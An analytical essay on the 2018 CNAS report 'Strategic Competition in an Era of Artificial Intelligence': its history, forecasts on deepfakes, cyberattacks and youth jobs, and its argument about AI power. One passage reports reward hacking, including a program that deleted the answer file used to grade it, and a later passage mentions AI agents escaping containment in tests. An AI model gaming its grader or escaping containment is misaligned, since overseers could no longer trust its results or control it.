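# "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence", the 2018 CNAS report

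## The report, its setting and its companion

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* is a report by Michael Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre on how artificial intelligence (AI) could shift power between countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published it on 25 July 2018. The report concludes that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, and that power will probably go to the countries that use it best, which may not be the ones that invent it. It also concludes that the United States had no effective national strategy for AI, and ends with eleven recommendations to the US government.

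### CNAS and Washington in 2018

CNAS had started its Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative exactly a year earlier. Urwitz (2017), in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, announced a project on how AI would change conflict and the balance of military and economic power among states. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* includes questions about whether the first country to develop an AI technology would keep its lead, which resources would gain value, and how likely a "race to the bottom" was, in which each side cuts back on safety to avoid falling behind. The competition report returns to all of these questions.

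Scharre directed the CNAS programme on technology and national security and led the initiative. He had worked at the Defense Department until 2013 and, according to TIME, led the group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and also had a role at CNAS. Two months before the competition report, he had made much of the same argument as sole author of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018). Kania was an adjunct fellow who, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Elsa B. Kania*, focused on "Chinese defense innovation and emerging technologies". Allen, also an adjunct fellow, had just finished a long report on AI and international security when the initiative began.

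Recent events had made the subject urgent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The report calls the match a "Sputnik moment" of sorts for China, after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. It mistakenly describes the original event as a Soviet launch of a person into space in 1958. Sputnik flew in 1957 with nobody aboard, and the first person went to space in 1961. On 20 July 2017 China released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) opens with the same two events, China's plan and Putin's declaration.

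The United States had no national strategy for AI. The Obama White House had issued three papers on AI in late 2016, and the Trump administration had held a summit and named AI a research priority. The military had begun Project Maven, which used algorithms to sort through drone video. At a CNAS (2018) briefing that March to present a new task force on AI, Scharre said that people in medicine, transport and finance were already discussing what AI would mean for them, but that there had been less discussion of this kind in national security. He later recalled, at CNAS's *The American AI Century* event, that anyone who had raised the topic in Washington a few years before sounded like a fan of science fiction.

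### One work in three parts

The competition report came third in a series, five weeks after the first. The first report, a primer called *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018), appeared on 19 June, and the second, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), on 10 July. The three read as chapters of one work, and in his preface to the primer Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, describes a single report that covers the basics of AI, its security uses, strategic competition and indirect effects. The competition report warns that states may put aside safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", but it has no such section, so readers have to go back to the primer to learn what those concerns are.

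The primer also distinguishes narrow from general AI, a distinction the whole series depends on. A narrow system has expertise in a single domain, while a general one, which was hypothetical in 2018, could apply its expertise broadly. The primer's example is AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which used one algorithm to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi but needed separate training for each and could carry nothing over from one game to the next. Horowitz expected narrow systems to be the most likely to affect militaries over the following two decades, and all three reports cover only narrow systems.

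Scharre and Horowitz, who wrote the primer, trace several dangers to this narrowness and to the way machines learn. The first is brittleness. A system that outperforms people under the conditions it was built for can fail suddenly when conditions change, because it does not understand the wider context and so cannot detect that its behaviour no longer makes sense. They recommend human supervisors who can step in.

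A second danger comes from badly specified goals. A learning system adjusts its behaviour to score well on an objective written by its designers, who may leave something out. The primer borrows the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers didn't tell it to avoid vases. A system may also satisfy the objective in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. One program learned to pause Tetris just before it lost. Another, in a boat-racing game, circled through the same targets for points and never finished the course. A third deleted the file of correct answers used to grade it and got a perfect score. In security, a program designed to keep malware off a network might lock out the human users, who are a major source of malware, or switch the computers off.

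Adversaries make these problems worse. Researchers had already fooled image classifiers into identifying a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign. Scharre and Horowitz did not expect such flaws to deter anyone from using AI. They point out that computers are easy to hack and governments use them anyway. The competition report's argument depends heavily on this point, since a race to the bottom requires states that know the risks and deploy AI regardless.

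### The companion report

Horowitz, Scharre and Allen wrote the second report with three CNAS colleagues, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle, but Kania did not work on it. The report's first half is a survey of illustrative security uses of AI, in no order of importance.

In cybersecurity, AI could help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held a contest in which machines attacked one another's software while patching their own. AI could also write deceptive emails tailored to each victim, which until then had required a person. Propagandists could use it to target the people most likely to believe them, run bots that spread their messages, and forge recordings. Platforms could use the same methods to detect propaganda, bots and forgeries, though the authors thought detection was falling behind.

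The report is most concrete on illicit finance. The United Nations estimates that law enforcement seizes about 1 percent of criminal funds, and one study found that 80 to 90 percent of banks' reports of suspicious activity had no value. Banks apply fixed rules, such as reporting any transaction over $10,000, and criminals learn to stay under the limit. A system that learned from the data could spot this pattern of evasion.

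The military uses listed in the report include drone video, decoys and radio jamming, where two AI systems might practise against each other as AlphaGo's successor did at Go. They also include accounting and logistics, where the report identified savings from commercial products that already worked. Intelligence agencies could translate and sift far more material than their analysts could read, but facial recognition would make it harder for their officers to travel under false names. Border agencies could watch for anomalies along unpatrolled stretches of border. Diplomats would benefit from machine translation and election monitoring, but would have to deal with forged testimony.

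The second half turns to indirect effects, which are more closely linked to the competition report. Horowitz and his co-authors argue that no country can keep a leading military with a declining economy, so AI's effects on work and politics also affect national power. The job estimates they cite differ widely. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 400 million jobs would be displaced worldwide by 2030 in its middle estimate and 800 million in its high one. Forrester, a research firm, expected 24.7 million jobs to be lost and 14 million to be gained by 2027. Large numbers of displaced workers could feed populism, nationalism and unrest, and perhaps conflict abroad if people blamed other countries for their losses.

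They argue that forgery threatens the shared facts that democratic debate needs. In their example, Watergate, President Nixon kept enough Senate support to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting, and lost it only when the public could hear him on tape approving a cover-up. Once anyone can fabricate a tape, a president in his position can claim that a real one is fake.

Six scenarios then describe how a country might emerge from AI-driven disruption:

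- **Bounty:** productivity rises so much that everyone gains, including people who lost their jobs.
- **Rising inequality:** displaced workers find new jobs, but the gains go to the owners of capital.
- **Resource curse:** the country grows rich, as some oil states have, without its people living better, even with a universal basic income.
- **Luddite's revenge:** machines destroy jobs and no new ones replace them.
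- **Generational dislocation:** the mismatch of skills lasts until a new generation, educated for the AI economy, takes over.
- **Fall behind:** the country resists AI to keep the peace at home and loses ground to others.

None of these is assigned a probability, and several could happen together. Only the last follows from a government's decision to refuse the technology. It also matters most for the competition report, in which the successful countries both adopt AI and plan for the disruption it brings.

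### The calculation about young workers

The companion report contains one piece of original analysis. McKinsey had estimated, for each sector of the economy, what share of job tasks machines could perform. The authors combined those figures with official US data on the ages of workers in each sector. In effect they computed a weighted average for each age group:

exposure of an age group = sum over all sectors of (share of the group working in the sector × automatable share of the sector's tasks)

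The authors found that the youngest workers, especially those aged 16–19 and 20–24, were the most exposed to automation. They attributed this to young people being the most likely to do routine tasks, and to these two groups being less likely to be highly educated. They expected automation to make education even more valuable, and thought it helped that the people hit hardest had the most time to study. But they also noted that many students pay for college with the entry-level jobs at risk.

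The sum cannot establish that explanation, because it gives every worker in a sector the same number. A restaurant chain's 19-year-old cashier and its 50-year-old accountant count as equally replaceable. The sum measures which sectors young people work in. It is plausible that they do the more routine tasks within those sectors, but this was an assumption.

### How three forecasts fared

The companion report said in July 2018 that forged audio and video still seemed wrong even to untrained people, but that fakes good enough to deceive them were probably less than five years away, which meant by mid-2023. The primer in the same series contradicted this by describing such fakes as already indistinguishable from the real thing. Still images beat the deadline easily. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, the forensics expert whom the companion report quotes on the "arms race" between forgers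 and detectors, found that people told synthetic faces from real ones 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. For voices, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, and took a clone for the real speaker in about 80 percent of cases. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred roughly $25 million after a video conference with fabricated colleagues. That is only one case, and it came some months after the deadline, but the forecast was about right, and any error on video was small.

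The report forecast that AI would make cyberattacks easier for unskilled attackers and let all attackers work at greater scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published cases of both. In August 2025 it described a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and who it judged could not have built the working parts without Claude. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Since then, directing these systems has required less human skill. In *Sovereign Agents*, written for CNAS, Ben Hayum notes that four leading developers each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of cybersecurity tasks. These cases fit the direction of the forecast, but I would not call it confirmed, because a developer's case reports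 cannot show how many people now carry out attacks who could not have done so before.

The third forecast, that automation would hit young workers hardest, has drawn the most research. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP, and ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while employment in the remaining occupations grew about 10 percent. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

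It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly agree. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and have since lost 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom, while the other 17 took exposed jobs below where they stood in 2018–2019. The gap was about 2 points in national survey data for 2022 to 2024, against 13 in the ADP records. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to the business cycle and a long-run mismatch of skills. But the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which is evidence against a purely cyclical explanation.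 None of this amounts to mass unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

The explanation in the 2018 companion report fits only in part. Whether work is routine does seem to matter. The payroll declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and varied at random whether the work was standardised or called for judgement. Managers' willingness to choose AI over a junior hire was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work called for judgement. These are stated intentions, but they point to the mechanism the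 companion report proposed.

The 2018 explanation fails on education, because it concerned young people with little schooling, whereas the occupations most exposed to language models tend to employ graduates. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among them. In their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and courses teach, more readily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, more schooling is a weaker defence than the companion report claimed. The evidence is tentative, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline, and the adjustment may remove either a rival cause or part of AI's own effect. Less educated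 workers are affected too. In occupations with few graduates, employment in the exposed jobs also fell behind, and the gap there extends to workers as old as 30.

The payroll records are also a poor test of the calculation as the authors ran it. They under-represent shops, hotels and restaurants, where many American teenagers work, and the main results leave out part-time staff. The forecast was roughly right about the age group and about half right about the reason, but its claim about teenagers remains largely untested.

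### The evidence in the competition report

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" argues from historical comparison, chiefly with earlier industrial revolutions, and from indicators of national strength such as investment, data and the supply of skilled people. It also includes studies of China, India and Russia, based on government plans, officials' speeches, press reports and other analysts' work. It has no experiment, no new dataset and nothing like the age calculation.

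## What past industrial revolutions are said to show

In the CNAS report, Horowitz and his co-authors class AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear bomb or a battleship. Electricity gave armed forces radio and radar, which changed how they fought, but also electric detonators, which only replaced burning fuses. The combustion engine made secure access to oil a condition of national power. If AI is like these technologies, counting AI weapons misses most of its effect, and it makes more sense to look at what happened to countries the last few times such technologies arrived.

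Past industrial revolutions affected the balance of power between countries in different ways. Britain moved first in the First Industrial Revolution and pulled ahead of France and Prussia, and other countries took decades to catch up. The Second, in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, had no single winner. The European powers, Japan and the United States competed over oil, coal, chemicals and cars, and the authors think the uncertainty of this competition helped create the conditions for the First World War. The Third, which brought microprocessors and electronics from the late 1970s, helped the United States extend its existing lead. So knowing that an industrial revolution is under way isn't enough to predict who will gain from it. To explain the differences, the authors ask how easily rivals could copy the new inventions and whether organisations changed enough to use them.

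### Copying and using

Rivals could usually copy an innovation. The French invented exploding shells, but the British adopted them faster and used them better. Germany's consistent-gauge railways were easy to imitate once the Franco-Prussian War had shown their value. The authors' main exception is stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect. It was a discrete technology with no civilian use, so foreign companies had no commercial reason to reproduce it, and the United States kept a first-mover advantage for about a generation. The authors consider such a lasting advantage rare, especially for technologies as broad as electricity.

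The report's main example of organisational change is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it, with HMS *Furious*, when the Royal Navy led the world in battleships, so British admirals saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for battleship guns. The United States and Japan, rising powers with less invested in the battleship, realised that a carrier was a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Other countries found carriers hard to adopt even after this use was well known. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent in 2018 after twenty years of work. He thought the United States risked making the same mistake with AI that the Royal Navy had made with the carrier.

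The history contains two errors. The misdated Soviet spaceflight does not affect the argument, since Sputnik did alarm Americans. More seriously, the report credits the First Industrial Revolution with enabling "Napoleon's levée en masse", the mass mobilisation that ended the age of small professional armies. But France's revolutionary government decreed the levée en masse in 1793, before Napoleon held power and before France had industrialised, so its origin was political. Horowitz had used mass mobilisation in the Napoleonic era as his example of a *non-technological* change in warfare two months before the report, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Without the levée en masse, the report has no military example for the first of its three revolutions, though its economic claim about Britain still stands.

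### Adoption capacity theory

The report's questions about copying and use come from adoption capacity theory, which Horowitz developed in earlier work and applied to AI in the May 2018 article. According to the theory, who adopts an innovation and how fast it spreads depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. An innovation requires a lot of organisational change when it disrupts what a military sees as its central task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

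These requirements affect rich states differently. A high price slows the spread of an innovation and protects rich states, because only they can pay it. A need for deep reorganisation can displace them, because established militaries have the most to change and the least reason to think change is necessary.

Horowitz expected image recognition tools to spread quickly and to give whoever had them first only a short advantage. Labelling objects in drone video is much like tagging holiday photographs, so companies in many countries have reason to build the software, and armed forces can adapt it. Adopting it also threatens nobody's career. Horowitz qualified his prediction because a military version needs protection against jamming, spoofing and hacking that a commercial one does not.

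In battle management, software would coordinate many crewed and uncrewed units at machine speed. Horowitz saw no obvious civilian counterpart, so rivals would have to steal the technology or develop it themselves. Using it well would also require new specialist jobs, different promotion rules, and perhaps swarms of cheap drones in place of a few expensive aircraft. He therefore expected the technology to spread more slowly and give the first mover a larger advantage, with a real chance that the leading military would fail to adapt. As a warning sign, he cited the US Navy's decision to fund the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft, rather than an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could take off from and land on carriers autonomously.

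In his contribution to a January 2026 collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz wrote that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting, "even for proven forms of AI". That fits his general view that organisations are the bottleneck, but it fits less well with the theory's claim that organisations quickly adopt commercial tools that disturb nobody. Ordinary bureaucratic friction seems to slow the adoption of those tools too.

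### Software that needs hardware

AI complicates the question of copying because it is software that takes a great deal of hardware to make. Training a system, the stage at which it learns from data, needs large amounts of computing power, or compute, and specialised chips. Better chips can cut training from weeks to hours, so developers can try more ideas, and some systems cannot be built without them. The trained system is a file that takes orders of magnitude less hardware to run than to create, and researchers in 2018 often published trained models for anyone to download. Rich countries and companies therefore have an advantage in training systems, but others can benefit by copying the results. How far a capability spreads depends partly on whether its owner will release or export it.

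This account was better than the one in Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published seven weeks later, which said that "AI is software—not hardware". The competition report expressly rejects that simplification.

Events have borne out the point about copying. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) lists ways knowledge about AI has spread. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret, but the model's release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. Developers also train models on the outputs of rivals' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent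 accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese developers. Arbel and Tokson's counterexamples are stealth technology and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the know-how is held in factories and by skilled workers.

The claim that models are cheap to run has held up less well. Reasoning models such as o1 do much of their computing while they answer, so a country with few chips can run a copied model, but not for many users or on many hard problems at once. Owners may also become less willing to share their models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS reports that in 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that could end its long support for models anyone can download.

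### Ding's rival reading

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding accepts the comparison with electricity but draws a different lesson from it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, debate his 2024 book of that name. Ding argues that power moves to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, whoever invents it and whoever dominates the glamorous new industries. What the successful countries had, in his account, was a broad supply of ordinary engineers. His reading of the three revolutions differs from the 2018 one:

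| Revolution | Competition report | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| First | Britain gained a long lead by moving first | Britain spread mechanisation widely, with many trained mechanics and engineers |
| Second | No single country dominated | The United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools, although Germany led in chemistry |
| Third | The United States extended its lead through innovation in computing and weapons | The United States put computers to wider use than Japan, which led in consumer electronics |

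"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" credits Britain with a first-mover lead that lasted decades, but also says that lasting technological advantages were hard to get in the 19th century. Both can be true if, as in Ding's version, Britain's lead came from using its inventions widely rather than from keeping them to itself.

The two sides agree on the main question, that using a technology matters more than inventing it, but they disagree about how fast it spreads and who benefits. Horowitz had suggested that commercially driven AI would spread rapidly among militaries and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, quote that passage and respond with a history of military electrification, which scholars who compared AI to electricity had hardly studied. They note that a systematic review of 60 cases of military innovation, co-written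 by Horowitz, does not mention electricity. The same omission weakens the CNAS report, because its best examples, the aircraft carrier and stealth, are specific military technologies, which it says AI is not.

Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, wireless, electric gun-firing and much else, all of which depended on engineers and suppliers from civilian industry. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in combat in 1904, but it could not exploit electrification as fully as Britain did. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. In civilian industry, the first dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had replaced one central engine with a separate motor for each machine. On this evidence, countries benefit more from a general-purpose technology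 when they have a strong industrial base in it, and laggards do not catch up just by buying the equipment.

Ding and Dafoe concede that Horowitz offered rapid levelling as only one scenario, and that he named the cost of compute as a reason it might not happen. The dispute is also partly about the meaning of *diffusion*. Horowitz means that many countries acquire a capability, while Ding and Dafoe mean that one country works it into everything it does. For example, a small state could download a good image recogniser and still need twenty years to build its forces around it.

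Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that no politician will stay interested through a lag of several decades. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan came close in the early 1990s, with about 85 percent of American output per head and 71 percent of total output. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most awkward question for Ding in passing when they ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers. Past technologies spread slowly largely because people needed time to learn new skills and redesign their work. If AI could do part of that work itself, it might spread faster than electricity did.

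### Races, real and imagined

Robert Work and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, had compared the contest for AI to the race to the moon. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" accepts only part of this comparison. Two governments ran the space race, whereas many countries compete in AI, among them Israel, Singapore and South Korea, and private companies do most of the inventing. The report suggests that these differences could make the competition more intense. Its conclusion returns to the comparison, however, saying that the United States "may very well be in a new space race", that its public and politicians have not yet had a "Sputnik moment", and that the shock might come only when China already has a decisive edge. This warning is hard to reconcile with the report's own account of history, in which decisive edges in broad technologies almost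 never come from the technology alone, so it makes sense only if China's edge came from putting AI to better use.

The report also warns that competition itself could lead to a race to the bottom on safety, especially if countries and companies believe that being first brings large advantages. It gives no example, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) gives one from aviation. The V-22 Osprey, a US military tiltrotor aircraft, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under time pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused one of the crashes, in which 19 of them died. The case shows that a military may skip tests to meet a schedule, but the pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The best evidence on competition between states is what officials say. Arbel and Tokson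 quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, using the reasoning the report warned about when he ordered AI into military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Some critics think that talk of a race helps to cause one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the rhetoric, and argued that either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since co-written a paper on where the rhetoric comes from. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that paper, the largest technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish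 line, so nobody can win the way the United States won the race to the moon. They also argue that each side sees the other's acceleration as aggressive and responds in kind.

In May 2018, Horowitz defended the space-race comparison as imprecise but useful if it got a slow government to act. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not deny that the competition is real, and they say the rhetoric reflects genuine changes in strategy. The remaining disagreement is practical, about whether the language does more to prompt officials to act or to frighten them into haste.

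Scharre has moved towards the critics. In the 2021 article he argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race, which scholars usually define by abnormal growth in military spending. He adopts a threshold of more than 10 percent a year, against a normal 4 to 5 percent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget, so doubling that sum would barely have increased the total. He prefers the term *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. He still considers the race to the bottom a real risk, and advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", which may tempt others to take shortcuts. That advice is hard to reconcile with the report he had co-written three years earlier, which referred to "the race for AI leadership" and its high stakes.

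### When AI is no longer narrow

All of this concerned narrow AI, and in 2018 anything broader seemed far off. Horowitz cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. A single leading model can now write, program, interpret images and plan. This weakens the contrast between image recognition and battle management, which assumed that each task needs its own software. If a commercial model that can run a complicated project can also help run a military operation, then battle management has a civilian counterpart, and the know-how should spread faster than Horowitz expected. The organisational half of his theory holds up better, because having a general-purpose model doesn't make an air force more willing to promote programmers over pilots.

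A more radical challenge is to compare AI with nuclear weapons instead of electricity, as Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the same Eric Schmidt who had invoked the moon race do in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance through superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and they propose to build deterrence on that threat. The comparison assumes that advanced AI, unlike electricity, has a threshold and that crossing it first matters enormously.

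Replies to this view appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which Horowitz co-edited. James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy every weapon at the first attempt, without rehearsal, while the rival could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep systems off any network. This may not be enough to keep the peace because, as Karl Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe, and fear that a rival is about to gain such a power could provoke an attack on its AI projects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the threshold exists, and hold that AI's effects will depend on long diffusion rather than on the moment when someone builds general AI, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports.

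Horowitz wrote in 2018 that no country seemed likely to get so far ahead in general AI that it could secure its gains before others caught up. So far he has been right. Chris McGuire, in the January 2026 collection, put the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months. The forecast is most likely to fail if AI speeds up AI research, because a leader whose systems improve their successors might pull away faster than others can copy. McGuire thinks such a takeoff may have begun, and cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes most of the code for new Claude models. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity limiting progress, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

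A lead can also grow in value without growing in length. If capability doubles at a steady pace and a rival trails by a fixed time, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

By McGuire's figures, the software tasks that the best models complete half the time grew in two years from ones that take a human expert two minutes to ones that take nearly five hours, doubling in length every three to four months. At that rate, the models of a rival seven months behind can manage tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader's. If capability doubled once a year, they could manage tasks two-thirds as long. Task length is a crude measure of national power, and slow adoption would still reduce the leader's advantage. But "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" judged a lead by how soon others could copy it, and in a fast-moving field a rival can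 copy everything within months and still face a much stronger opponent.

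## The six elements of AI power and the country studies

If most AI inventions can be copied, a country's strength has to come from something other than keeping them secret. The authors of the 2018 CNAS report looked for AI's equivalent of the oil that combustion engines had made essential. They admitted that it was "hard to know at this point" and offered six possibilities:

- The right data. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, needs large datasets to perform well. But data isn't interchangeable in the way that refined oil is. Mobile phone records are useless for training a system to recognise objects in satellite images.
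- Talent. In 2018 there were far more worthwhile uses for AI than people able to build them, and new PhDs could often command $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A country can train such people or attract them from abroad.
- Compute, because training original systems takes so much of it.
- Organisations with the incentives, staff and strategy to adopt AI, for the reasons the aircraft carrier illustrates.
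- Public-private cooperation. Private companies lead in AI, so governments that want it for national security have to get it from them.
- Willingness to act. A country may restrict AI to protect privacy or other values, for example by regulating the use of health data, and so give up some useful applications. The authors left open how much power this would cost.

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" gives no weights or measures for its six elements of AI power. Readers therefore can't use the list to tell whether a country with plenty of data and few chips is stronger than one with plenty of chips and little data. The list is more useful for deciding what to look into than for ranking countries.

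### Plans, task forces and budgets

The study of China is the longest of the three country studies. China's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 involved more than 15 government bodies and set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion) by 2030. A three-year action plan followed in December, and cities began to write their own plans. Beijing planned an AI park costing 13.8 billion RMB ($2.12 billion) for up to 400 companies. Businesses had started before the government did. The search company Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and a laboratory in Silicon Valley a year later. Some of the CNAS authors thought the Chinese strategy followed principles from the Obama administration's papers on AI.

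The Chinese government then named leading companies to a "national team", assigning autonomous vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba's cloud business, medical imaging to Tencent, and speech to iFlytek. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, civilian technology was also supposed to reach the army, which wanted AI for planning, command, intelligence analysis, war-gaming and uncrewed vehicles. The army calls this next stage of its modernisation "intelligentization". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, warned his colleagues that "if you don't disrupt, you'll be disrupted". "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" noted that smart cities would also strengthen the Communist Party's control over society.

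India was at an earlier stage. By one estimate, AI could add $957 billion to its economy in 2035, but Indian AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. They also often lacked large enough datasets. Few of India's thousands of engineering colleges taught what an AI specialist needs. The commerce ministry set up a task force in August 2017, and the defence ministry's production department set up another in February 2018. A state laboratory for AI and robotics, founded in 1986, had worked on a robot sentry. India and Japan also planned to develop uncrewed ground vehicles together.

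Russia spent very little on AI, about 700 million rubles ($12.5 million) according to the study, which cited a projection that private investment would reach 28 billion rubles ($500 million) by 2020. The defence ministry and arms manufacturers led the work, whereas companies led it in the United States and China. Kalashnikov was reportedly testing a machine-gun module that used neural networks to identify targets, and a missile maker was working on weapons that could choose their own direction. According to the study, these efforts could matter on the battlefield even without a strong civilian industry.

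The report devoted only a sentence or two to each of three smaller countries. Israel was investing in both military and commercial AI, Singapore led South-East Asia in AI investment, and South Korea used algorithms to help monitor its border with the North. The authors expected rich countries with small populations, such as Israel and Singapore, to make the largest relative gains, because AI lets employers replace labour with capital. The American strengths they listed included the world's best universities, the most advanced academic researchers, and companies such as Google that already held huge amounts of data.

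The figures in these studies measure different things. China's trillion RMB was a target for one industry, India's $957 billion was a forecast for a whole economy, and Russia's $12.5 million was an estimate of current investment. Plans and task forces are good evidence of what a government wants and whom it has told to do it, but poor evidence of capability and no evidence that anyone will carry the plan out. The Russian study has a further weakness, because it takes much of its account of new weapons from the officials and companies promoting them. It also describes Viktor Bondarev as head of the air force in one paragraph and chairman of a parliamentary committee in another, which suggests that it draws on press reports from different dates. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges some of these limits, saying that it "remains to be seen" whether China's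 local schemes would work and whether India would produce a national strategy at all.

### Where the countries stand now

Of the six elements, compute is the easiest to count, and it shows the widest gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

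Other estimates give China a larger share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data but measures capacity in gigawatts, which raises China's share to about 11 percent, as expected if Chinese-owned chips do less computing per unit of electricity. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives China 15 percent and the United States 75. Ownership also doesn't show exactly who uses the computing power, because companies rent it from one another. China's true share might be two or three times Epoch's figure, but that would still be a small fraction of America's.

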